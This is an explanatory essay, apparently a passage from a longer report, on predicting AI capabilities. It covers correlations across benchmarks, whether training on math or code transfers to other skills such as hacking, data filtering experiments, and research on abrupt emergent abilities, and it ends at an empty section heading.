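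Burnham describes two possible reasons for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability affects performance on very different tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs its own work, but developers work on many at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. But a jump in mathematics is good evidence of a jump in hacking only in the deep world, because in the contingent world hacking would improve only if a developer had also worked on it or on something close to it.

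Burnham thought that Claude's uneven profile was weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI later reported in *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) that Claude models were still unusually good at software, but that the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general level. The mathematics scores may have caught up because Anthropic put more work into the subject, or because skill in other subjects eventually carried over. Only experiments that train a model on one subject and test it on others can distinguish these explanations.

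Zhu found another sign that a single number leaves out some information about a system's abilities. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either one general factor or three factors. With simple linear methods, three factors gave better predictions, but they reduced the average squared error by only 0.037 on a scale where the total variance is 1. With methods based on decision trees, the single factor gave better predictions. The general factor therefore accounts for most of the predictive power, and researchers are still unsure what the rest consists of.

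### Predicting one subject from another

Suppose scores in mathematics and hacking have a correlation of 0.8 across past models, and a new model jumps to two standard deviations above the average in mathematics. The best prediction for its hacking score is

0.8 × 2 = 1.6 standard deviations above the average

The prediction has a typical error of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the mathematics score would be a valuable warning, because the model would have about a 25% chance of also being at least two standard deviations above average in hacking, compared with about 2% for a model picked at random.

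This calculation assumes that the new model got its high score in the same way as past models did. To see why, split each score into a part that comes from the general factor and a part that is specific to the subject. If the factor matters equally in both subjects, a correlation of 0.8 means that on average 80% of a model's lead in mathematics comes from the general factor. That part carries over to hacking, and the rest does not. The prediction changes if the developer obtained the gain in an unusual way:

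| Share of the mathematics gain that comes from the general factor | Predicted gain in hacking (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| All of it | 2.0 |
| 80%, as in past models | 1.6 |
| 25% | 0.5 |
| None, because the training was aimed only at mathematics | 0 |

The correlation of 0.8 describes past models and is the same in every row. If a developer starts training heavily on competition problems, the old correlation may keep predicting large gains in hacking that don't occur. Conversely, if a developer trained a model directly on hacking, the danger would not show up in its mathematics score.

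Developers began to use much more reinforcement learning when they trained reasoning models. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found that three of four measures of progress rose two to three times as fast among reasoning models as among earlier ones. These were the ECI, METR's measure of the length of tasks that models can complete, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The fourth, an index based on WeirdML, kept rising at the same rate, although someone relying on the earlier relationship between the measures would have expected it to accelerate too. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their new training at tasks like those in WeirdML. However, it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the change, so it could have missed a modest acceleration.

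Krakauer went further and argued that the general factor had weakened. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models released after reasoning models arrived. The later group contained just four models, and with so few, random scores could easily produce a first component that large. Zhu's average correlation of 0.79, from 96 model versions almost two years after reasoning models arrived, is much better evidence. The general factor has persisted through the change in training so far, although scores in individual subjects can still diverge from it.

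Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* can help show when a gain is narrow. It recalculates a model's capability using only its mathematics or software benchmarks. A model with a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 is as good at mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160, but does less well in other subjects. If a new model's mathematics ECI rises sharply and its general ECI barely changes, the gain is probably narrow. The gap between the two will understate how narrow it is, because the mathematics benchmarks also count towards the general ECI. Epoch AI scales these indices to rise at the same overall pace, so they can show a jump by one model but not whether AI systems as a whole are improving faster at mathematics than at other subjects.

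### Task length in different fields

METR's *time horizon* measure makes it easier to compare the pace of progress in different fields. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. METR first measured it on software and research tasks, then applied a similar method to nine existing benchmarks in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025).

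The best models of early 2025 had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, programming contests, mathematics contests and science questions, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. Their horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at a similar rate. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving system was doubling much more slowly, about every 20 months. METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential.

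Two fields can therefore rise together while one stays far behind the other. A 50-fold gap is between five and six doublings, so at four months per doubling, the field that is behind needs almost two years to reach the other's current level. This matches METR's estimate that computer use was about two years behind software. If the gap stayed steady, results in software would give about two years' notice of the same level of skill at operating a computer.

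But the gap may not stay steady. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of the two computer-use benchmarks, attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. If one weak component holds back a whole task, fixing it could close much of the gap in a single release. The gap with self-driving, however, was growing. In the 20 months Tesla's system would need to double its horizon, the horizon in a field with a four-month doubling time would grow 32-fold.

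Levels of ability still differed widely between subjects a year later. In January 2026, METR (2026) put the software horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, while the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. The software estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than 20 hours, so a difference of a few tens of per cent between two models on this measure is no reason to expect one to be more dangerous than the other.

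### The tests that are missing

Most of this evidence comes from tasks that a computer can mark. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks are probably weighted towards mathematics and reasoning, and METR notes that its comparison left out most of the skills needed in management and nursing, two of the most common highly paid occupations in the United States. Developers can use very similar tasks for reinforcement learning, so scores in different subjects may rise together because the tasks are all easy to train on, while skills that are hard to mark improve more slowly.

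*The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) shows mathematically that the number of significant components in a table of benchmark scores is only a lower limit on the number of separate abilities. An ability will not show up as a significant component if the models in the table hardly differ in it, and no statistical method can detect an ability that no benchmark measures.

The high correlations also partly reflect what companies chose to build. Nearly every model in these tables is a language model that a company built to be useful at many things. AlphaZero is missing because it cannot answer a question in words. A table that included hundreds of narrow programs like it would show a much weaker general factor.

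The gap in testing is even larger for dangerous capabilities. The ECI includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI had to add 34 of them to build a separate index of hacking skill. High correlations among tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge make it more plausible that hacking skill rises with them, but they don't measure whether it does.

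## Does training on mathematics or code improve other abilities?

Researchers use controlled experiments to test for *transfer*, which is when training in one subject, such as mathematics, improves ability in others. They train a copy of a model on a single subject and compare it with the original. If the copy also improves at something it never practised, the training caused the improvement. Correlated scores cannot show transfer, because developers often work on several subjects at once.

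### Training on mathematics alone

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) first tested more than 20 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) that were good at mathematics, using twelve benchmarks. Four benchmarks tested mathematics, and four tested other kinds of reasoning, such as coding, planning and graduate-level science. The last four needed little reasoning and tested skills such as following instructions or answering questions about a conversation.

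To measure transfer, they first calculated the average relative gain in each group, compared with the model from which the developer had started:

relative gain = average of (new score − old score) / old score

They then divided the gain outside mathematics by the gain in mathematics:

transferability index = 100 × (relative gain in other group / relative gain in mathematics)

An index of 0 means no transfer, and a negative index means that the model got worse at the other tasks.

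Huan and colleagues concluded that most of the models failed to carry their mathematical gains to other fields. In their detailed results, which cover fifteen models, the failures were mostly on tasks that need little reasoning. On those tasks, the index was negative for all nine models trained with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, often written by a stronger model. It was positive for five of the six trained with reinforcement learning. On other kinds of reasoning, only one of the fifteen had a negative index. Dangerous tasks such as hacking involve a lot of reasoning, so these figures are less reassuring than the overall conclusion.

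The models had different starting points and training data, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They took Qwen3-14B-Base, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that had been through pretraining only, and trained copies of it on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned to reproduce step-by-step solutions by a larger model, and the team kept only solutions with the right final answer. Another copy wrote its own solutions and received a reward when its final answer was right. These are the scores, in per cent:

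| | Mathematics (average of four tests) | Coding | Graduate-level science | Tasks needing little reasoning (average of four tests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.7 | 29.7 | 42.6 | 45.7 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 49.8 | 21.9 | 55.9 | 21.1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 40.6 | 57.7 | 53.2 |

Both copies improved greatly at mathematics, by similar amounts. But supervised fine-tuning made the model worse at coding and more than halved its score on the tasks that need little reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised the model's scores in every column.

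The reinforcement-learning copy's average relative gain was 175.9% in mathematics and 51.6% on the tasks that need little reasoning, so its index was 51.6 / 175.9, or 29.3%. The supervised copy's index was −41.2%.

The positive figure depends heavily on one benchmark, CoQA, which tests questions about a conversation. Without it, the index would fall from 29% to about 5%. The CoQA score rose from 10.0% to 28.2%, a relative gain of 182%, because the starting score was so low. A pretrained model that hasn't been trained to follow instructions may also be able to solve a problem but fail to give the answer in the form a test expects. The original model scored only 10.7% on a multiple-choice planning test, below what guessing would normally achieve, and both training methods raised this to more than 65%. Some of the apparent transfer is therefore probably just practice at answering questions.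 This is a weaker explanation for the gain in coding, because the original model could already solve almost 30% of the problems.

### Why the training method might matter

Huan and colleagues think supervised fine-tuning damages other skills because it pushes a model towards somebody else's way of writing. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, so training mostly makes it more likely to write things it already sometimes wrote.

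To check this, they compared each trained copy's probabilities for the next *token* (a word or part of a word) with the original model's. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions differ more. On an instruction-following test, the divergence was 0.019 for the reinforcement-learning copy and 0.283 for a copy trained on short solutions with supervised fine-tuning.

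One of the test prompts was for an email telling a boss that the writer was quitting. Reinforcement learning had changed the ranking of 14 tokens in the reply, and supervised fine-tuning had changed 158. Many of the 158 were words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which are useful in a long mathematical solution but not in a short email.

The supervised copy may still have had some of the skills it seemed to lose. Its score on HaluEval, a test of telling factual text from invented text, fell from 35.7% to 2.3%. Random guessing should score far higher, so the copy was probably failing to give usable answers.

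Other measurements fit the explanation less well. Huan and colleagues measured how far training shifted the activity inside the network, and the size of the shift did not predict how many points a model lost. On the tasks that need little reasoning, the shift was 36.9 for the reinforcement-learning copy and 38.2 for the supervised copy in the table, although their scores differed by 32 points. The copy trained on short solutions shifted by 113.7, about three times as far, but lost fewer points than the supervised copy in the table.

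The team also used a learning rate fifty times higher for supervised fine-tuning. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the weights, so part of the damage may come from these larger changes.

In 2026, *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* challenged the idea that supervised fine-tuning only teaches a model to memorise. It found that scores in other fields fell at first, then recovered and improved if training continued for long enough, so a team that stops early could mistake a temporary fall for a permanent one. The result also depended on the quality of the worked solutions and the ability of the original model. Reinforcement learning still seems to produce transfer more reliably, but the training method alone is not enough to predict whether abilities will transfer.

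### Reinforcement learning in other fields

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train copies of two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. They trained each copy on 3,000 problems from one of six fields, then tested it in all six. The fields were mathematics, coding, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables of data, and "simulation", which means predicting what a program will do without running it.

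Scores in mathematics, coding and science often rose after training in a different field. Scores in logic, simulation and tables barely moved unless the model had trained in that field, even though simulation seems closely related to coding. Cheng and colleagues think this is because pretraining data includes a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so training in almost any field can draw out what the model has already learned. Pretraining data includes much less material like their logic puzzles, so the model has to learn to solve them from scratch.

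Within mathematics and coding, training in other fields raised scores more on easy tests than on hard ones. On the hardest tests, such as ARC-AGI, it made almost no difference.

Cheng and colleagues also compared two finished models that both started from Qwen2.5-32B. Open-Reasoner-Zero came from a separate team that had concentrated on mathematics, and GURU-32B was their own model, trained on all six fields:

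| Test | Open-Reasoner-Zero | GURU-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 47.5 | 34.9 |
| Graduate-level science | 55.7 | 50.6 |
| Competitive programming | 22.0 | 29.3 |
| Questions about tables (HiTab) | 63.3 | 82.0 |
| Zebra puzzles (logic) | 0.5 | 45.2 |

The mathematics specialist was well ahead on competition problems but could hardly do the logic puzzles. Anyone who used the mathematics scores to guess which model was better at programming or logic would have guessed wrong.

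Focusing training on difficult mathematics can make a model worse at other tasks. Cheng and colleagues trained the smaller model either on a mixture or mainly on difficult mathematics problems. The mathematics-heavy training gave a higher score on AIME (21.7% versus 15.8%) but a lower score on HumanEval, an easy programming test (73.1% versus 82.3%).

Other studies found different amounts of transfer. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reported that training a model with 3 billion weights on algorithmic tasks improved its algebra by 29.1% and its geometry by 22.3%. Training on games improved algebra by 21.8%, although the model did poorly at the games. Since it had little skill at games to transfer, the training probably made it better at using algebra it already knew. By contrast, *Breaking Barriers* found large gains on tasks similar to the training data but inconsistent gains elsewhere, and sometimes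 none in fields that require different reasoning patterns.

These results may differ partly because the studies used different tests. Algebra is similar to algorithmic work, and both are common in pretraining data, so a study that tests algebra will probably find more transfer than one that tests logic grid puzzles.

The choice of original model also matters. The training experiments in Huan et al., Cheng et al., *REASONING GYM* and *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) all used Qwen models, which may be unusual. Cheng and colleagues cite experiments in which Qwen's mathematics scores rose even when the rewards were random or known to be wrong, an effect that was much weaker in other families of models. Transfer also occurs in other models, however. In Huan and colleagues' survey, a Llama model from Meta trained with reinforcement learning had an index of 88.5% on other kinds of reasoning,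 compared with 10.0% for a similar Qwen model.

The best evidence on code comes from pretraining. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) separated plain code from text that mixes code with explanations, and trained models on different combinations. Plain code made models better at programming but did not by itself make them better at difficult mathematics. With a fixed amount of training, it could also displace material that would have helped more with mathematics.

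### Drawing out an ability the model already had

If reinforcement learning mostly makes an existing ability more reliable, the original model should also succeed sometimes when it has many attempts. Researchers test this with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem in only 5% of attempts has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁴) of solving it at least once in 64 attempts.

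Cheng and colleagues found that the smaller Qwen model matched its trained version on AIME when each had 64 attempts at a problem. Training had made the model more likely to succeed on the first attempt but had not let it solve more of the problems. On zebra puzzles, the trained version stayed ahead, which suggests that it had learned something new. The larger trained model also stayed ahead on AIME, and the results varied with the settings for generating answers, so pass@k (the share of problems solved within k attempts) is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

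Giving a model a hundred attempts at each dangerous task could provide an early warning, because it may reveal an ability that a single attempt might miss and that the next round of training will make reliable. This matters especially for hacking, because an attacker can often tell at once whether an attempt has worked and, if it hasn't, try again.

### Removing a field from the training data

Researchers can also test transfer by removing a field from training and checking whether the ability disappears. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. Moonshot described it in its announcement as a version of Kimi K3 trained with much more reinforcement learning, in hundreds of fields at once.

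Moonshot noticed that the model became steadily better at exploiting security flaws as this training continued. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the public release, the company removed both but kept ordinary coding tasks.

The company then tested the models on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux operating system. The AI agent received the program's source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the agent's choosing. The results appear in Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*:

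| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security material removed | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security material kept | 90.5% |

The full training added 57.2 percentage points, and 47.7 of them (83%) remained after the removal. Percentages near the top of a scale can hide real differences, though, and the removal doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. The logistic scale that Epoch AI uses for its index allows for this by comparing the logarithms of the odds of success:

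full gain = ln(0.905 / 0.095) − ln(0.333 / 0.667) ≈ 2.95

gain after removal = ln(0.81 / 0.19) − ln(0.333 / 0.667) ≈ 2.14

On this scale, 73% of the gain remained. Either way, most of the improvement in hacking did not depend on the security material that Moonshot removed.

The experiment does not prove that all the remaining gain came from coding. Moonshot removed material only from the later stages, so K3.1 Pro kept whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining. The filter may also have missed some material. The model trained in hundreds of fields, so skills other than coding, such as planning a long task, may have helped too.

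Filtering worked much better in biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without documents related to biological threats. Their strongest filter removed every document containing two or more terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

The researchers tested the models on harmless questions about topics that overlap with weapons work, such as laboratory techniques for studying viruses. Always choosing the longest answer got 46% right on the original test, so the team left out questions that models could guess from the options alone. They also used a harder version in which the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance, although their general knowledge and common sense were as good as before.

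The knowledge was also hard to restore. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about the missing topics, more than ten times as much as models with earlier kinds of safeguard could withstand. But when O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it usually answered well, because the filter had removed the facts but not the ability to read and use them.

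This may explain much of the difference between the two experiments. The result of a particular virus experiment appears in only a few documents, and a model cannot work it out by reasoning, so removing those documents removes the fact. To exploit a flaw in a program, however, a model has to trace what the code does, predict where it fails and test the prediction, and it can learn to do all of this from ordinary software. Moonshot's test also supplied the source code and a hint, much as O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer.

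O'Brien and colleagues draw a related distinction between precise knowledge and general tendencies, such as writing toxic text. Other researchers had found filtering much less reliable against such tendencies, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model can learn them without learning any particular fact.

The biology and hacking results are still hard to compare directly. Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly 3 trillion weights, more than 400 times as many as the biology models. O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start of training and asked factual questions, whereas Moonshot filtered late and set practical tasks. To separate these effects, researchers would need to filter security material from the start, then test the same model on security facts and on finding flaws in code it can read. Until someone does this, the distinction between knowledge and reasoning is a plausible but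 unproven explanation.

### How the source of a gain changes its meaning

Two models with the same mathematics score can therefore warrant different predictions about their other abilities. If a developer trained the model to copy worked solutions, the score is weak evidence of coding ability, and the training may even have weakened other abilities. If the developer used reinforcement learning on a capable general model, the model will probably improve somewhat in other fields that were common in pretraining, including coding. Moonshot's result suggests that better coding can also improve hacking ability, even when a developer tries to leave hacking out.

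Kimi K3 may be a case where strong general scores would lead people to overestimate a model's hacking ability. It was weak at hacking for a model of its general level, and NIST, the US standards agency, measured its score at 32% on a separate test of exploiting flaws. The Decoder offered a possible reason. The US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. Anthropic blocks requests for advanced hacking help, so those outputs would contain plenty of programming but few exploits. If this explanation is right, K3 learned to imitate a generally capable model without gaining much of the hacking skill that usually accompanies general ability. Its next version gained most of that skill after far more reinforcement learning.

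These findings are harder to apply to the most advanced models. The controlled experiments used models with at most 32 billion weights, trained on a few thousand to tens of thousands of problems, usually from one field. Developers of leading models train on many fields at once, so broad gains like those Moonshot reported for K3.1 Pro may not involve any transfer.

Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a gain came from transfer, because developers keep most details of their training data secret. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies had mentioned filtering harmful material, but none had specified what it removed, how much, or how it checked the results. Maier notes that even Moonshot's unusually open announcement omitted the rest of its training data and the computing power it used. A developer could help outsiders judge a jump in mathematics or coding without publishing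 its data, by naming the fields it trained the model in and reporting scores with and without the training most relevant to a dangerous ability, as Moonshot did.

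## Do dangerous abilities appear suddenly?

When each generation of models scores a little higher than the last on a dangerous task, developers can extend the trend and estimate when the score will become worrying. If the score stays at zero for several generations and then jumps, they can't do this, and any warning has to come from some other measurement made while the models still fail the task.

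A gain can also look more sudden to outsiders than to the model's developer. Moonshot saw Kimi's hacking skill rise steadily during training, while outsiders saw only a jump between two releases.

### The first lists of emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an *emergent ability* as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. The paper plots published results for five families of language models against the amount of computation used in training. On eight tasks, scores stayed close to chance until training reached a certain scale, then rose well above chance.

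They also listed the scale at which each ability first appeared. These are some of their examples:

| Ability | Model family | Number of weights | Training computation (arithmetic operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding eight-digit numbers, after fine-tuning to write out the working | LaMDA | 40 million | 9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2 × 10²² |
| Beating chance on MMLU overall | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3 × 10²³ |
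| Beating chance on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers | Gopher | 280 billion | 5 × 10²³ |
| Beating chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

A failing score can mislead. On Word in Context, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be at fault. Google's PaLM later passed with the same basic design and about eight times the computation.

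The same ability can appear at different scales in different model families. Wei and colleagues counted 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion weights beat chance but larger models from two other families did not. Better training data may explain the difference. A developer therefore cannot use a table like this one to determine how large a model has to be before it becomes dangerous.

### The scoring argument

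A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model has the same chance of getting each one right, and it earns a point only if all ten are right. If mistakes are independent, the chance of earning the point is the accuracy on one step multiplied by itself ten times:

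| Accuracy on each step | Average number of steps right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7 | 3% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |

The middle column rises gradually. In the last column, the improvement from 70% to 80% adds only 8 percentage points, while the smaller improvement from 90% to 95% adds 25. A short test exaggerates the effect, because a model that succeeds 3% of the time will score zero on a 20-question test more than half the time.

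Schaeffer and colleagues wrote the argument as a formula. They supposed that the chance *p* of choosing the right token rises smoothly with the number of weights *N*:

p = exp[−(N/c)^α], where c is positive and α is negative

If the answer has *L* tokens and all of them must be right, then

accuracy ≈ p^L

When answers are longer, accuracy stays near zero for longer and then rises more steeply. The approximation assumes that errors are independent, which the researchers acknowledge is false, but its curves look much like the published ones.

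"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" first tested on arithmetic whether sudden jumps in ability come from the way answers are scored, using four GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion weights. When answers were scored as right or wrong, the ability to multiply two-digit numbers or add four-digit numbers seemed to appear suddenly. When the same answers were rescored by *token edit distance*, the number of changes needed to turn the model's answer into the right one, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance under right-or-wrong scoring.

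Next they looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by hundreds of researchers. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had identified in it appeared under two scoring rules. One gave credit only for an exact match, and the other only for ranking the right option first. This percentage is less striking if most of the tasks used those rules anyway. The stronger evidence is that the jumps disappeared when the team rescored LaMDA's answers on some of these tasks with the *Brier score*, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the truth.

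Finally, the researchers created jumps on purpose. They trained small image-processing networks whose average error fell smoothly with size, then counted an image as reconstructed only if its error was below a cut-off. This made the ability to reconstruct images seem to appear suddenly as the networks got larger. The same happened when they gave a network credit only if it classified every image in a set correctly.

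These experiments show that the scoring method produced several well-known jumps, but Schaeffer and colleagues said explicitly that they were not claiming language models cannot have emergent abilities.

### Jumps that remain under smoother scoring

Wei replied in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, that for many tasks people want the exact answer. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 needs 38, and 37 is no use even though it is close. Wei also pointed to a task, transliterating from the phonetic alphabet, where a smoother measure still had a sharp bend. A smooth measure gives warning only if people can use it to predict when the exact score will rise, and Wei and colleagues had not managed to do that in their analysis.

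In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, the computer scientist Tianshi Li similarly noted that the scoring argument did not explain how to predict which measures would jump, or when. Alex Tamkin of Anthropic said in the same article that published studies still showed jumps on one-step tasks.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) provided the most systematic evidence for such jumps. It compared models by *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text. The loss for each token is −ln(p), where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, and the pretraining loss is the average over all tokens. A loss of 2.2 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−2.2, or about 11%.

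Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave them twelve tests. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of the tests, scores improved from the beginning as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2, then rose. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and English and Chinese versions of a set of math word problems, so they represent only two kinds of task.

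To check whether scoring explained this, the team measured the probability that the models gave to the right answers on the two exams. That probability also stayed flat until the loss reached about 2.2. The Brier score, where lower is better, fell earlier, but this was misleading. On questions with four options, a model that gives 100% probability to a random answer gets an average Brier score of 1.5. If it gives each option 25% instead, its score falls to 0.75, though it is no better at picking out the right answer. The models' Brier scores did not fall below 0.75 until the loss reached the same threshold. Smooth improvement on a smooth measure can therefore mean that a model has become less overconfident but is no closer to solving the task.

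In these experiments, the scores were flat at first and then rose gradually. Once the rise begins, developers can follow the trend, and they have time to act if the dangerous level is well above the starting point. But they cannot use a loss of 2.2 as the threshold for their own models, because the figure depends on the training text and how the developer divides it into tokens. Du and colleagues also warned that larger models may not have further thresholds of this kind.

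### Luck in training

Two models of the same size, trained on the same data, can end up with different abilities because their weights start at different random values, set by a *random seed*. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that on some tasks, models trained from different seeds fell into two groups, one that succeeded and one that failed. The proportion that succeeded rose gradually with model size.

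Suppose 10% of training runs produce an ability at one model size, 50% at the next size up and 90% at the one after that. Someone who trained a hundred models of each size would see a steady rise. A company that can afford only one run at each size will see the ability appear all at once, at a size that depends partly on luck. It also cannot conclude from one failure that another run at the same size would fail.

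Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied what changes inside a model when an ability appears suddenly. They used Pythia models, which have public copies saved throughout training, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten models with 160 million weights and all ten with 410 million learned it, but some of the smaller ones never did. In an example run, the probability of the right next token stayed very low for a long time and then rose abruptly. Only one token had to be right, so multiplying the probabilities of many steps cannot explain this jump.

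The jump coincided with a change in the model's *attention heads*, the parts of the network that control how much it draws on each earlier token. The researchers took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after the jump and inserted them into the copy of the model saved just before it. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier model already had most of what it needed and lacked only a few attention patterns.

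These results make real jumps more plausible, but the models were tiny. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 7,000 times as many weights as the largest Pythia model in the study. A task such as breaking into a network also depends on many learned patterns, and if models acquire these at different times, the overall ability could still improve gradually.

### When every step has to succeed

For some harms, the all-or-nothing score is the right one. An attacker who completes nine of the ten steps needed to shut down a power station has not shut it down. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, makes this argument in *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023). An athlete in training can jump a little higher each month, but their chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply once their typical jump nears a metre. Measuring each jump still gives good warning of when the athlete will clear the hurdle.

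For many real tasks, nobody knows the right thing to measure. Barak points out that researchers may be unable to break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts, especially before anyone has solved it. They may then predict a larger model's loss precisely without knowing which new tasks it will solve.

So a dangerous ability can appear quickly in practice even if every skill behind it improves gradually. The scoring argument helps forecasters who know the steps and can test them separately, but it is no reason to expect the damage to grow gradually.

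### Looking for an ability before it shows

Researchers have tried several ways to detect progress in a model that still appears to fail. The simplest is to give partial credit for each step of a task. If testers see that a model gets each of ten steps right 80% of the time, they know that a modest improvement on each step could triple its 11% success rate on the whole task. This works only if they have identified the steps.

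Another method is to measure pass@k with far more attempts. A model that fails a task 100 times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as 3%, but after 100,000 straight failures, the rate is almost certainly below 0.003%. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) had models keep trying until they succeeded once or twice, with a limit of about 100,000 attempts. The paper estimated the success rate by dividing the number of successes by the number of attempts.

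With this method, they found success rates of around one in 100,000 in small models that would have scored zero on an ordinary test. On many tasks, the success rate *P* followed a regular curve as the number of weights *N* grew:

P = exp(−cN^−α), where c and α are positive

The team fitted curves of this kind to models with 30 million to 1.5 billion weights, then predicted the scores of a model with 2.4 billion. For their best prediction, they fitted each question separately and also used the model's loss on the right answers:

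| Test | Predicted success rate | Actual success rate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming), first series of models | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.402% | 4.279% | 3% |
| Date Understanding | 0.352% | 0.346% | 2% |
| Emoji Movie (naming a film from emojis) | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The first result is remarkable, but it is the best of four, and the target model was only 1.6 times as large as the largest model used for the fit. The method also does not work on multiple-choice tests, where a model that knows nothing will soon guess the right answer.

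On five of eight tasks that asked models to pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples, success rose faster than the formula predicted, by a growing margin. Hu and colleagues call this "accelerated emergence". They proved that if each step of a many-step task follows the formula, progress on the whole task should instead slow to the pace of the hardest step. They suspect that larger models develop a second, better way of solving the problem, which overtakes the first. If so, a curve fitted to small models would underestimate large ones, which is more dangerous than overestimating them.

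For multiple-choice tests, researchers can instead examine the probability that a model gives to the right answer. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how closely this probability follows training computation in five families of models. On ARC Challenge, a science test unrelated to Chollet's puzzles, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. But when they compared the right answer's probability with those of the wrong options, only 40% of questions had a correlation that high, and the correlation was weaker still for accuracy.

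To predict a model's score on a multiple-choice test, a forecaster has to predict the probabilities it gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the most tempting wrong one 1%, with the rest going to words that aren't among the options. It gets the question right. A larger model that gives them 4% and 5% is twice as likely to produce the right answer, but it gets the question wrong because the wrong option is now more probable. Switching to the Brier score did not solve this problem.

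### Fine-tuning a smaller model

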